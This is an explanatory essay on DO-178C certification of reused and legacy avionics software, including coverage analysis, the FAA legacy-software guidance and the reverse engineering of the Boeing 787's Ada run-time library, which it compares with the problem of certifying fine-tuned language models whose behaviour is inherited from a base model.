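# Certifying systems built on inherited components, from reused avionics software to fine-tuned models

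## What certifiers examine and what a fine-tuned model inherits

Safety-critical industries rely heavily on previously developed software, which is software that existed before the project that now uses it. New avionics, airframes and engines are rare, and according to O'Reilly's *Software Reuse*, a chapter from an engineering handbook, most aviation software projects are derivatives of existing systems. A reused component has behaviour that its new user did not specify and cannot fully trace. Its makers may have built it for another aircraft under an older standard, and someone must decide whether it is safe to install even though its records may be incomplete or lost.

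A company that adapts a large language model is in much the same position. It takes a model that another developer has trained, trains it further on a far smaller set of data, and deploys it. Most of what the model does comes from the earlier training, which the company usually cannot inspect. Aviation has had rules for software since the early 1980s, including rules for inherited software, and they offer a useful comparison for certifying fine-tuned models.

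### Hazards, levels and objectives

The central document is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA completed in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the series to 1982. DO-178B, published in 1992, was a complete rewrite. DO-178C mostly corrects and clarifies DO-178B, so explanations from the 1990s and 2000s still largely hold.

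In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the airworthiness regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it too, in *AMC 20-115D*, its counterpart to the FAA's document. DO-178C is not law, but nearly everyone who wants to certify airborne software follows it.

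Engineers first assess the safety of the whole system, asking what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard if a given function failed. The worst credible effect determines the software level, a grade from A to E, which in turn determines how many objectives the developers must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author of the work must do the checking.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent checker |
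|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

A typical objective is that test cases exist for every high-level requirement. Developers prove they met it with life cycle data, the records of how they planned, specified, built, tested and controlled the software. An applicant submits a core set of these records to the FAA and must produce any others on request.

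DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct that argument themselves, and they found the steps from evidence to conclusion hard to discern. They also found that the argument depends on a sound safety assessment and sound system requirements, both of which DO-178C assumes, and that it relies critically on the integrity of the records. Missing or doubtful records therefore weaken the case that a component is safe enough.

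### Why testing is not enough

For the most critical functions, testing the finished product cannot replace examining the records, because the tests would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time between them is 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about ten billion hours. When *n* copies run at once, the expected time to see *r* failures is that average multiplied by *r*/*n*. With one copy, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years. With ten thousand copies it is still 114 years, and a single failure provides very little evidence for an estimate.

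Nor does it help to fix faults as they turn up and extrapolate from the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this kind to data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate of a program fell as programmers removed its bugs. According to the model, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take some 340,000 years. (Years of trouble-free service run into the same arithmetic, though regulators give such a record some weight.)

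So certifiers look at how the developers worked as well as at what they delivered. An article on DO-178B in Communications of the ACM lists definition and control of the development process first among the keys to a safety-critical system. Well-kept plans and reviews can give certifiers reason to think that the developers knew what the software was for and looked in a disciplined way for anything else it might do, but nobody can derive a failure rate of one in a billion from them.

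### A function that nobody asked for

The search for that "anything else" begins with requirements. Developers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, refine them into low-level ones, and write code to satisfy those. Some requirements arise during this process, when a design choice creates behaviour that the higher-level requirements did not mention. Under DO-178C, developers must justify each of these added requirements and pass it to the people assessing the system's safety (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). They must also keep trace data, which link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can then start from a requirement and look for its code, or start from a piece of code and ask why it is there.

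Suppose a fuel display has two requirements. It must show the fuel on board in kilograms and light a lamp when the quantity falls below 500. Years ago a programmer added a third function, which no requirement mentions, to help technicians check the screen on a workbench. When a mode selector reads 7, the display shows a fixed 2,000 kilograms. The testers work from the two requirements, as DO-178C requires, and every test passes. But a pilot who somehow got into mode 7 with nearly empty tanks would still see 2,000 kilograms.

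Requirements-based tests may miss this function because nobody had a reason to write a test for it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives this as the main reason for a second check, structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests ran. In the example, the analysis would show that no test reached the line for mode 7, and tracing back from that line would lead to no requirement.

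The required test coverage depends on the level. For Levels A to C, the tests must run every statement in the program. For Levels A and B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "X or Y", three tests are enough, with only X true, only Y true, and both false. MC/DC generally takes at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* inputs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, the minimum is 37 tests, compared with about 69 billion for every combination, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

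Coverage analysis can also expose simple mistakes that tests miss. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement for "A and (B xor C)", where "B xor C" is true when exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types B in place of A, but the code still passes four tests that reviewers had accepted as adequate. The analysis then shows that the tests have not exercised the xor properly, and an engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should find the error.

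When coverage analysis finds code that no test has run, the usual explanation is a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code, or deactivated code. Rapita Systems, a company that sells coverage tools, recommends writing the missing test or requirement. The difference between dead and deactivated code matters a good deal for reused software.

DO-178B defines dead code as code that cannot run in any operational configuration and traces to no requirement, as quoted in a 2010 draft from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, an international working group on weaknesses in programming languages. The remedy is to remove it. Deactivated code is there on purpose and may, for instance, serve another customer's version of the product or a mode that only maintenance staff use. Pothon stresses that deactivated code does trace to requirements, and that under DO-178C developers must plan for it early and build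 in a mechanism that keeps it from running by accident.

The function in the fuel display could be dead or deactivated code. If nothing in the aircraft can set the selector to 7, and no document explains the function, it is dead code. If the designers wrote a requirement for a bench-test mode and a guard that blocks it in flight, it is deactivated code. The worst case is that the function is live, because the selector can reach 7 in flight, and no requirement covers what happens then.

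### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers write the fairly short program that runs the network, but they set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training happens in stages, and different organisations may carry out different stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer feeds the network a vast collection of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network acquires grammar, facts, programming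 skill and habits of reasoning this way, along with the prejudices of the people who wrote the text. No list of requirements covers any of these, because the only specification is to predict the text well.

A model at this stage continues documents and makes a poor assistant. In assistant training, the developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then usually uses reinforcement learning. People or other models score the model's answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer has written aims for this training, such as following instructions and refusing to help with weapons. But the weights are still shaped by many examples and scores, and nobody can point to where in them a given aim ended up.

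A third party may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The model that the fine-tuner starts from is the base model. (Some researchers use that term only for a model fresh from pretraining, but here it also covers models that already have assistant training.) In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, which takes a lot of memory. Many fine-tuners instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs less memory, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

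LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. In place of a *d* by *k* matrix *W*, the fine-tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and the rank *r* is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. The fine-tuner can keep the correction in a separate file or add it to *W* permanently. While the file is separate, anyone can remove it and recover the base model exactly, which makes it clear how much of the product is inherited.

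Often the next step is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest point on a much coarser grid. The people who quantize a model may have had no part in training it. Rounding changes the whole model slightly, and it can erase fine-tuning changes that were smaller than the gaps in the grid.

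### What comes with the weights

The fine-tuner has good records for the last stage but few or none for the stages that produced most of the behaviour. The aviation checks also do not carry over easily. No weight traces to a requirement, and structural coverage means little because a single prompt passes through every layer of an ordinary network and uses nearly all its weights. One test would therefore give almost complete coverage while revealing very little about how the model will respond to the next prompt.

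The useful unit for a model is therefore the disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whether or not anyone has observed it. A model might answer thousands of medical questions soundly in English but invent dosages when asked the same questions in Swahili. It has that disposition before any Swahili speaker writes to it. The bench-test mode in the fuel display is similar in that it also appears only with the right input. But an engineer who finds that mode can delete a line of code or put a guard in front of it, while a fine-tuner who finds the invented dosages can only train the model further or put a filter around it, and has no code listing to search for other such problems.

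Safeguards are also dispositions. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is encoded in the same weights as everything else, and training for an unrelated purpose changes those weights or adds a correction to them. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore has to find out which unwanted behaviours of the base model remain and which of its safeguards have been lost.

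## How DO-178C treats legacy and reused software

A regulator may have approved previously developed software years ago under an older edition of DO-178, in which case the applicant mainly has to show that the approval still fits the new aircraft. If the software has no acceptable development record, as with a commercial operating system that was not designed for aircraft, the applicant has to build the whole case for approval.

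### An old approval on a new aircraft

The original DO-178 classified software as critical, essential or non-essential. DO-178A (1985) used Levels 1, 2 and 3, and DO-178B introduced the letter levels still used today. Regulators approved the software in many airborne systems under these three editions. AC 20-115D, the FAA's 2017 advisory circular accepting DO-178C, includes a flow chart for reusing this "legacy" software, and EASA's AMC 20-115D contains an almost identical procedure.

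Suppose the maker of the fuel display from the previous section won approval for it in 1988, at DO-178A Level 2, for use in a turboprop. The display still contains mode 7, the forgotten workbench function. DO-178A called for tests of a program's logic and computations, but the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) point out that it gave no criteria for how thoroughly the tests should exercise the code. The testers could therefore have met the standard without running the line for mode 7. The maker now wants to install the display in a new regional jet.

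The flow chart starts with usage history. The maker identifies any safety-related difficulties in service, airworthiness directives (binding orders to correct an unsafe condition) and open problem reports, which describe unfixed faults. If any of these could affect safety in the jet, the maker must plan how to resolve them. It must also correct any related weaknesses in its development process before it reuses the software.

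Suppose one problem report is still open, on a fault that makes the digits vanish for two seconds whenever the electrical supply switches from one generator to the other. The maker left the fault alone in the turboprop because it happened rarely and on the ground. In the jet it might happen during an approach, so the maker has to reassess it.

The next step is to compare software levels. The software must meet the level that the jet's safety assessment assigns, regardless of the level the turboprop required.

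### The fuel display at Level B

Suppose the jet has a separate low-fuel warning system, and the safety assessment assigns the display Level B. Under the FAA's table of equivalent levels, software approved at DO-178A Level 2 satisfies Levels B, C and D. If the maker changes nothing and the usage history is acceptable, the original approval may serve as the basis for approving the software in the jet.

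This route doesn't require measuring structural coverage, so the mode 7 function could end up in the jet unnoticed. The FAA warned in its *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49) that software approved under the older editions might lack the testing assurance that DO-178B introduced.

The order was also more cautious about equivalence between levels. Its chapter on legacy systems, written in 2003, treated Level 2 as automatically equivalent only to Levels C, D and E. For Level B, the entry in its table read "NO/Analyze", and the applicant and the certifier had to agree on what further analysis was needed. That chapter was still in force when the FAA published AC 20-115D in July 2017, so for eight months the FAA had two current documents with different guidance on the same software.

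The FAA cancelled the order on 29 March 2018 and replaced it with Order 8110.49A. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the agency cut the chapters on legacy software, change impact analysis and reused records to remove "duplication or conflict". Some of their topics had moved to AC 20-115D or AC 00-69, and the FAA dropped others. The new order covers only software reviews and conformity inspections. The old order's explanations and examples remain useful, but applicants can no longer rely on it as current policy.

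One of those examples concerns whether the new aircraft will use the software in the same way, a question that has no box of its own in the flow chart. An air data computer, which calculates speed and altitude from air pressure, has been flying in piston aircraft below 14,500 feet. Someone installs it, unchanged, in a corporate jet that cruises at 50,000 feet. Under the old order, a difference this large meant that the applicant had to assure the software to DO-178B, even though the same code was already approved. The safety assessment and the part of DO-178C on changes of aircraft now cover this question.

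### Changing one number

Suppose the jet burns fuel faster than the turboprop, and the maker wants the program to light its lamp at 900 kilograms instead of 500. The maker must do a change impact analysis, a documented study of how far the change extends, what it could affect and what engineers must verify again. It then does that verification and summarises the results in its certification plan or in its closing report to the certifier.

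The fullest public list of what to examine is in the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), also known as AC 20-148, which takes it almost word for word from the cancelled order. It has ten items, and engineers use whichever of them apply. For the fuel display they might look like this:

| Analysis | What engineers would check for the new threshold |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, code and tests depend on the 500-kilogram limit |
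| Memory margin | Whether enough spare memory remains |
| Timing margin | Whether the program still finishes each update in time |
| Data flow | Which other components read the threshold |
| Control flow | Whether the new value alters which parts of the program run, or when |
| Input and output | Whether the signals from the fuel probes and to the lamp still meet their requirements |
| Development environment | Whether a newer compiler would produce different machine code |
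| Operational characteristics | Whether the lamp flickers when fuel sloshes around the 900-kilogram mark |
| Maintenance requirements | Whether technicians need a new periodic check |
| Partitioning | Whether the barriers between this program and others still hold |

The FAA also lists results that could mean trouble, including a memory margin below 5 percent, a timing margin below 10 percent, and a change that requires engineers to redo more than half of the coverage analysis for the links between components. Any change to warnings or alerts is on the same list, so the new threshold deserves attention even though it is a single number. The old order ruled out counting lines of code to decide whether a change was minor. Its examples of minor changes included reformatting maintenance information and adjusting a setting within a range that engineers had already tested.

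A good analysis saves a lot of work because, under the old order, the parts of the program that a change neither altered nor affected could keep their existing approval. Components that the change affected but did not alter needed tests of their functions and their links to other components, but not necessarily a new check of their internal coverage. This approach depends on separating the parts a change affects from those it doesn't, and someone who has fine-tuned every weight in a language model cannot separate the weights that way.

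The maker must also decide which standard to follow when it makes the change. It may keep using DO-178A if it has maintained its old plans, processes and tools, can still use them, and does not intend to claim that the result satisfies DO-178C. If it uses model-based development, object-oriented technology or formal methods, the FAA must also have accepted its processes for these on an earlier project. If the 1988 compiler ran only on a computer that has since been scrapped, the maker can no longer use its old tools, so it must bring all its processes up to DO-178C and make the change under those.

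### The fuel display at Level A

If the software in this example is instead installed in a jet with no separate low-fuel warning, a false reading could lead the crew to run out of fuel in flight, so the safety assessment assigns Level A. The code and its usage history are the same as before, but DO-178A Level 2 does not satisfy Level A. The maker must upgrade the development baseline, bringing the software's records and processes up to DO-178C, even if it doesn't plan to change the code.

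The maker can still use any old records that meet today's objectives, but it has to supply whatever else Level A requires. For a program from 1988, much of the missing evidence is likely to be structural coverage, and measuring that coverage would expose mode 7.

DO-178C calls such a function extraneous code, meaning code that traces to no requirement. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) explains that the term includes dead code but is broader, so it also fits a function that a pilot could reach. Whether the maker deletes the function or documents and guards it, the program changes, so the maker needs a change impact analysis after all.

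Whether anyone discovers mode 7 thus depends on the jet's warning system, not on how well the programmers did their work in 1988. The FAA is willing to rely on an earlier certifier's judgement and a clean usage record at Level B, but at Level A it wants the evidence that DO-178A did not require.

A program approved as "essential" under the original DO-178 remains acceptable for Level B only if a certifier has already accepted it at that level. A program approved under DO-178B at too low a level needs an upgrade, which the applicant may carry out under either DO-178B or DO-178C.

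### Software with no acceptable record

The flow chart assumes that an approval exists. For software without one, the applicant has to turn to DO-178C itself, where section 12.1 covers previously developed software of every kind. It deals with four circumstances:

- **The software changes.** Engineers analyse the change and verify again everything that it alters or affects.
- **The aircraft changes.** The safety assessment of the new installation determines the level, and the existing evidence has to be good enough for it.
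- **The application or development environment changes.** A new processor, a new compiler or different neighbouring software can make the same source code behave differently, so engineers must work out which earlier tests still count.
- **The baseline is inadequate.** The applicant upgrades it until the software meets the objectives for its new level.

Two further parts of the section, on configuration management and quality assurance, require the applicant to keep the reused software under the same controls as the rest of the project and to trace it to its earlier version.

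The provisions on upgrading a baseline matter most here because they also apply to commercial off-the-shelf software, airborne software developed under other guidelines, and software older than DO-178. None of these gets easier objectives. Off-the-shelf software has to satisfy the same objectives as new software, and the applicant has to add to the software's records where they fall short. An applicant may propose a different method, but EASA will approve it only if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

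DO-178C gives the applicant some choice in how to close the gap. The applicant can regenerate the missing records by working backwards from the code. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016) notes that DO-178B expressly allowed this. The applicant can also claim credit for service history, or do more verification, for example by writing tests against newly stated requirements and measuring how much of the code they run. An applicant can combine these methods, and would probably have to for a Level A component with no records.

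### Limiting what a component can harm

The applicant can also redesign the system around the component so that its failures matter less, which lowers the level it has to meet. In an example from the old FAA order, a navigation function runs on an operating system developed earlier for another purpose. A blank navigation display has only a minor effect on the aircraft, but a display showing a false position usually has a major one.

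The operating system has to meet Level C as long as a fault in it could produce a false position. Engineers can separate it from the navigation software by partitioning, which means building barriers that stop one piece of software from corrupting another's memory or taking its processor time. If they can show that any failure of the operating system will stop navigation and never cause it to give a false position, the operating system needs to meet only Level D, which has fewer than half as many objectives.

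To justify this reduction, the applicant must verify the barrier to the highest level of any software in the system, because the reduction depends on it. The applicant must also consider failures that occur in several places at once. If both pilots' navigation computers run the same operating system, one fault could blank both displays at the same time. Losing both may be worse than a minor failure, in which case the argument for Level D fails.

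Monitoring serves a similar purpose. Suppose the fuel display uses an off-the-shelf library to calculate how much fuel is on board. A small separate program could subtract the fuel that has flowed to the engines from the quantity at take-off, and blank the display if its result differs from the library's by more than 200 kilograms. The crew would lose the reading, which is inconvenient, but they would not see a false one. Engineers can also add a wrapper, which is code that checks a component's inputs and outputs. DO-178C adds that when a component receives data from a lower-level one, reviewers should confirm that it can protect itself from erroneous inputs.

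Missing design records matter much less for Level D components. Under the cancelled order, FAA reviewers of previously developed Level D software checked that low-level requirements, a software architecture and source code existed, but in general relied on tests of the finished functions rather than judging the quality of these items. The applicant first had to show that the component could cause nothing worse than a minor failure.

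Containment does not improve engineers' understanding of the component. It works when they can identify every route by which a fault could reach the rest of the aircraft and place a trustworthy safeguard on each one. This is feasible for an operating system that can only stop or keep running. It is much harder when the component's ordinary output might be misleading, because a monitor then needs an independent way to determine the right answer.

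### Components made for reuse

Much of this trouble arises because a component's first developer had no reason to prepare records for anyone else. The FAA issued AC 20-148 in 2004 for suppliers who intend their software for several customers, such as the makers of operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols. Before then, there was no procedure for carrying accepted data directly from one company's project to another's. For each new system, a supplier had to either resubmit its records and repeat the work, or trace the data back through an earlier approval and justify it for that system.

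Under AC 20-148, the supplier states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit for each DO-178B objective. Full credit means that the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, has nothing left to do for that objective. If any work remains, the credit is partial, even when the supplier has specified the work exactly. The supplier must also state its assumptions, such as that the integrator will use the same compiler with the same settings. An integrator who does otherwise loses the credit that depended on that assumption.

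The supplier then has to hand over a substantial package, which includes:

- the requirements, design description, source code and executable code, with an index of the exact versions;
- a description of the interfaces, with the memory, timing and hardware that the component needs;
- installation procedures and limitations;
- test cases, procedures and results, especially for tests that the integrator must repeat on its own hardware;
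- every open problem report, with an analysis of its possible effects;
- whatever data the integrator needs to finish the objectives that the supplier has met only in part.

The supplier must also analyse any behaviour of the component that could harm a user's system. Components made for many customers often contain deactivated code, and the supplier and user must both document how they keep it from running. A supplier that wants to protect its source code can place some of the data in escrow if everyone agrees, but the FAA must still be able to inspect it. The supplier must also preserve the data needed for later changes, so that the aircraft can still be supported if the supplier goes out of business.

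If the first project succeeds, the FAA writes the supplier an acceptance letter. A later integrator can use the unchanged component within the limits of the letter, and the FAA need not review the component's data again unless a concern arises. But the letter includes the caveat that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project". Each new integrator must check that the supplier's assumptions hold for its own aircraft, complete the unfinished objectives and look into any problems earlier users had.

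The letter also covers only the exact version that the FAA accepted, so a changed component has to go through acceptance again as part of a project. An integrator who changes it without the supplier's help becomes responsible for all the applicable objectives, including those the supplier had already met. Fine-tuning someone else's model is this kind of modification, and the company doing it has usually received nothing like the supplier's package.

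AC 20-148 is still active, and the FAA lists it on its *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* page beside AC 20-115D and Order 8110.49A. AC 20-148 still refers to DO-178B throughout.

### What the rule costs and why regulators keep it

Companies have long complained about paying for the same evidence more than once. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes the older approach as informal and variable, with integrators settling each project separately with their local FAA office. Operating systems were a particular problem. The FAA issues standing authorisations for many kinds of avionics, but it ties them to functions such as navigation. Marty Gasiorowski, a certification manager at Honeywell, told the magazine that an operating system could not get one. AC 20-148 was meant to reduce the repeated work.

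Unclear wording can add to the work of certification. When EASA consulted the industry on its software guidance, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association objected that "software components" had no universally accepted definition, and warned that leaving the term open to interpretation could lead to "vastly differing levels of effort".

One can also fairly object that the burden falls unevenly. The 1988 fuel display can enter a Level B installation based on its old approval, although nobody has ever measured how much of its code the tests ran. A commercial operating system with far more hours of use, and perhaps far better tests, must meet every Level B objective because no aviation authority has examined it before. This difference would be hard to defend if the only aim were to rank the two programs by how likely they are to fail.

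The best defence is that an approval reflects both the quality of the code and a comparison of the software with the needs of a particular aircraft. The supplier of a general-purpose component cannot make that comparison alone. AC 20-148 acknowledges that such a supplier will probably be unable to trace its requirements to those of the whole system, or to confirm that its design decisions are safe there. The old order raised a similar concern about problem reports, because a supplier may lack the expertise to tell whether a fault in its component would endanger the aircraft.

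A lower standard for software of unknown history would be difficult to justify. The software level reflects what would happen to the people on board if the software failed, and that does not change because its developers kept poor records. A lower standard would also reward suppliers for losing their records or never making them. The present rule gives them a reason to keep good records, since a supplier with a complete package of evidence can sell it to each new customer.

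After the sale, the supplier must keep a list of every company that uses the component, and each company must report problems in service to the supplier and to the authority that issued the acceptance letter. An airworthiness directive against any system that contains the component may end the component's reusable status for all the others.

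## Rebuilding missing records for the Boeing 787's Ada library

Reverse engineering, the DO-178C option of working backwards from the code, can replace missing records, as it did for a small software library on the Boeing 787. The library's source code was public, but the rest of its life cycle data was not available. The FAA still accepted the library for use with applications up to Level A.

### A public library with no public records

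Programs in Ada, a language designed for critical systems, use a run-time library for some operations, such as arithmetic on very large numbers. The compiler, which turns source code into machine code, supplies this library, which becomes part of the finished software. A fault in the library could affect any application that relies on it.

The 787's library comes from GNAT, an open-source Ada compiler that AdaCore maintains. Verocel, a firm that verifies other companies' software, produced the missing records for a cut-down version of the library on behalf of Smiths Aerospace, which later became GE Aviation.

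The library served no particular aircraft function, so it had no aircraft requirements. Verocel took the high-level requirements from the Ada 95 Reference Manual, which defines the language, and from AdaCore's description of the Ada subset meant for Levels A and B. It derived the low-level requirements and design from the code. AdaCore's engineers then checked whether the new documents matched what they had meant the code to do and filed a problem report for each mismatch. Engineers acting for the FAA approved the package after four audits.

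This account comes from Romanski and two colleagues, who had an interest in the outcome. Two of the three worked for Verocel, which sells reverse engineering services, and the third worked for a consultancy, Certification Services. Verocel (2009) announced that the two firms had won an FAA contract to study reverse engineering. The resulting study is not FAA policy.

### A square root, step by step

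Suppose a library contains an old routine for calculating square roots. Given a number X, it returns 0 if X is 0. Otherwise it starts with X as its guess and, twenty times, replaces the guess with the average of the guess and X/guess. For X = 4, the guesses run 4, 2.5, 2.05, 2.0006 and soon settle on 2.

Engineers first put the exact version of the code under configuration control, so that everyone works from the same text, and check it against a coding standard. One of them then writes the low-level requirements. A good requirement for a square root routine would be that it returns the square root of any non-negative number to within a stated error.

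Writing that sentence requires deciding how large an error is acceptable and what should happen if X is negative, and nobody can settle either question by reading the code. Verocel faced the first question with the real library. Its engineers could usually deduce a function's purpose from the code and the documents, but not how precise the mathematical functions had to be.

The engineer files a problem report on each question, then asks a subject matter expert, someone who knows what the finished product should do. The expert checks the Ada manual, finds that a square root routine must raise an error when its input is negative, and decides that results must be correct to one part in a million.

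Reviewers compare the code with the completed requirements and find that it fails both. If X is a trillion, the routine returns about 1.28 million instead of one million because twenty rounds are too few. If X is −1, the second guess is 0, so the next round divides by zero.

The library's owner could fix both faults. Romanski and colleagues would also accept a routine that mishandles negative numbers if analysis showed that the program never passes it one, although they would still recommend fixing it. That analysis is possible for a finished application but not for a general-purpose library, because nobody knows who its future users will be.

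From here the work follows the usual order. Testers write tests from the requirements, trying 0, 4, a trillion and −1, and measure how much of the code the tests execute. The engineers also record trace links from the manual to the requirements, the code and the tests.

### How a bug becomes a requirement

Suppose the engineer had hurried and written that the routine "shall start with X and take the average twenty times". A tester would follow the same twenty steps for a trillion, write down 1.28 million as the expected answer, which is 28 percent too high, and see the test pass. The records would show a requirement for every line of code, a test for every requirement, and complete coverage, even though the routine is wrong.

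Certifiers saw this central danger of reverse engineering early. In *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*, Rierson and Lingberg (2003) argued that the process must establish that the data are correct, that people understand the software, and that the software does what the system needs. They rejected some developers' view that generating the missing data was enough.

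Unwanted functions can go unnoticed in the same way. Mode 7 in the fuel display stands out because it traces to no requirement. But an engineer who writes a requirement for every piece of code will write one for mode 7 too, a tester will test it, and coverage analysis will then find nothing wrong. Romanski and colleagues warn that this can happen with debugging code that programmers forgot to remove, because it no longer looks like dead code once it has requirements.

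They also describe a door that uses two electrical pulses, one to release the latch and then another to drive the door. When engineers fitted a quicker latch, it closed before the door could move, so a programmer added a delay that held the latch open longer. The door worked, and the delay became a requirement, but nobody told the system's experts. The extra current heated the wire and created a fire hazard.

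As their main safeguard, Romanski and colleagues propose banning low-level requirements that merely paraphrase the code. A requirement has to add something, such as the purpose of a calculation or the reason for a limit, and reviewers should check that it does. It also should not be too far from the code, because reviewers then cannot tell whether one follows from the other.

Reviewers should also ask whether everything in the code is necessary, whether anything is missing, and whether the translation between code and requirement is correct. It is easy to neglect the question of what is missing. If a list of warning colours began as red and green and someone later added amber, a faithful description of the old code will leave amber out. Only someone who knows the system or checks the list's definition will notice the omission.

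Engineers should also report a suspected fault as soon as they see it, without waiting for the formal review. Added requirements must go to the safety assessors, as on any other project. The delay in the door latch should have gone to them too. The certification plan should name the experts and state that the project uses reverse engineering.

Verocel did not follow all of this advice in its work on the Ada library. Its checklist for reviewing requirements had no item on whether they were too close to the code, and its company-wide plans did not provide for subject matter experts, although the project's own plan gave AdaCore's staff a reviewing role. Romanski and colleagues still judged the library's requirements distinct enough from the code, and recommended that Verocel correct both omissions.

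### The regulators' doubts

By 2003 several applicants had proposed reverse engineering, each with a different process. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, set out its concerns that June in a position paper, CAST-18. Romanski and colleagues go through these concerns one by one. Among them are that:

- applicants might describe only conventional development in their plans, so that certifiers learned of the reverse engineering too late;
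- the requirements might barely differ from the code;
- the software might be unstable, with no acceptable service history;
- nobody might be available who could explain the original design decisions;
- functions that the aircraft needed for safety might be missing.

Most of their answers amount to better planning and review, and they point out that conventional projects can have many of the same faults. They are less persuasive on the complaint that nobody had justified the method itself. They reply that many projects had used it and nearly all had won approval. This shows that certifiers accepted the results, but not that the software was sound.

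DO-178B was also inconsistent about reverse engineering. One passage explicitly allowed it, while another required developers to derive low-level requirements from high-level ones, which they cannot do if they derive them from the code. CAST-18 could not resolve this because CAST's papers were "neither policy nor guidance documents", according to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page. CAST has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed its links to the papers.

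To find out how common the practice was, the researchers sent a survey in July 2010 to mailing lists and online groups with a combined 3,995 members, many of whom probably belonged to more than one. Only 162 people replied. They averaged 16 years of experience in software development, and about 30 percent of them approved software for a living. Sixty-three had worked on a project that used reverse engineering, and only one of those projects had failed to win approval.

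Certifiers disagreed about the method. Eighteen percent said they rejected any project that used it, while 53 percent would approve one without additional information if it met DO-178B's objectives. Developers reported that the authorities had asked for something extra on 38 percent of projects. About 60 percent of developers had access to experts in the subject, so a large minority apparently worked without the people the method most depends on. These percentages are only a rough guide to the industry, because there were so few replies and they came from people who chose to answer.

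### What thirteen projects found

Verocel's own records are more informative. Romanski and colleagues analysed 13 of its completed projects, all of which had won approval. The projects totalled about 250,000 lines of code, an average of about 19,000 each, and 61 percent of the code was Level A. The programs already ran, and Verocel's customers had debugged and informally tested them.

Verocel's engineers still filed 2,064 serious problem reports, about eight for every thousand lines. A problem was serious if the owner had to fix it, or should have fixed it and had to justify not doing so. Of the reports, 1,464 (71 percent) concerned errors in the code and 252 concerned errors in the requirements that customers had supplied. Another 99 led to changes in what the software was meant to do, and subject matter experts checked all of those.

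| How engineers found the problem | Serious reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working out requirements and design from the code | 1,108 | 54% |
| Formal review | 315 | 15% |
| Noticing it while working on something else | 168 | 8% |
| Tests based on the requirements | 364 | 18% |
| Coverage analysis | 87 | 4% |
| System tests | 22 | 1% |

Engineers found more than half of the problems while trying to state what the code was for. This is good evidence that the work is not clerical, since a program that simply turned code into prose would have missed most of these errors and recorded them as requirements. The later methods had fewer errors left to find, so the table does not show that tests are weak.

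Romanski and colleagues also compare these projects with conventionally developed military software, which they estimate has ten serious errors per thousand lines, based on a 1997 book by the software researcher Capers Jones. The comparison is shaky because Jones's figure covers errors from the first requirement onwards, whereas Verocel received code that its customers had already debugged. Verocel also graded half of the errors it found as serious, against 13 percent in Jones's data. Customers reported no significant errors after delivery, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how long they had used the software.

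Later work on GNAT shows that errors can survive certification. AdaCore's *Proving the Correctness of GNAT Light Runtime Library* (2022) reports bugs in the library's code, even though variants of it had been certified at the highest levels, with requirements, traced tests and coverage analysis. In 2019 an outside auditor examining one unit for use in space complained that a division function was too complex to assess and asked for more comments. AdaCore's engineers reread the code and found that the function failed to raise an error when the result was too large. Another function in the unit could overflow in two places. None of these faults was critical.

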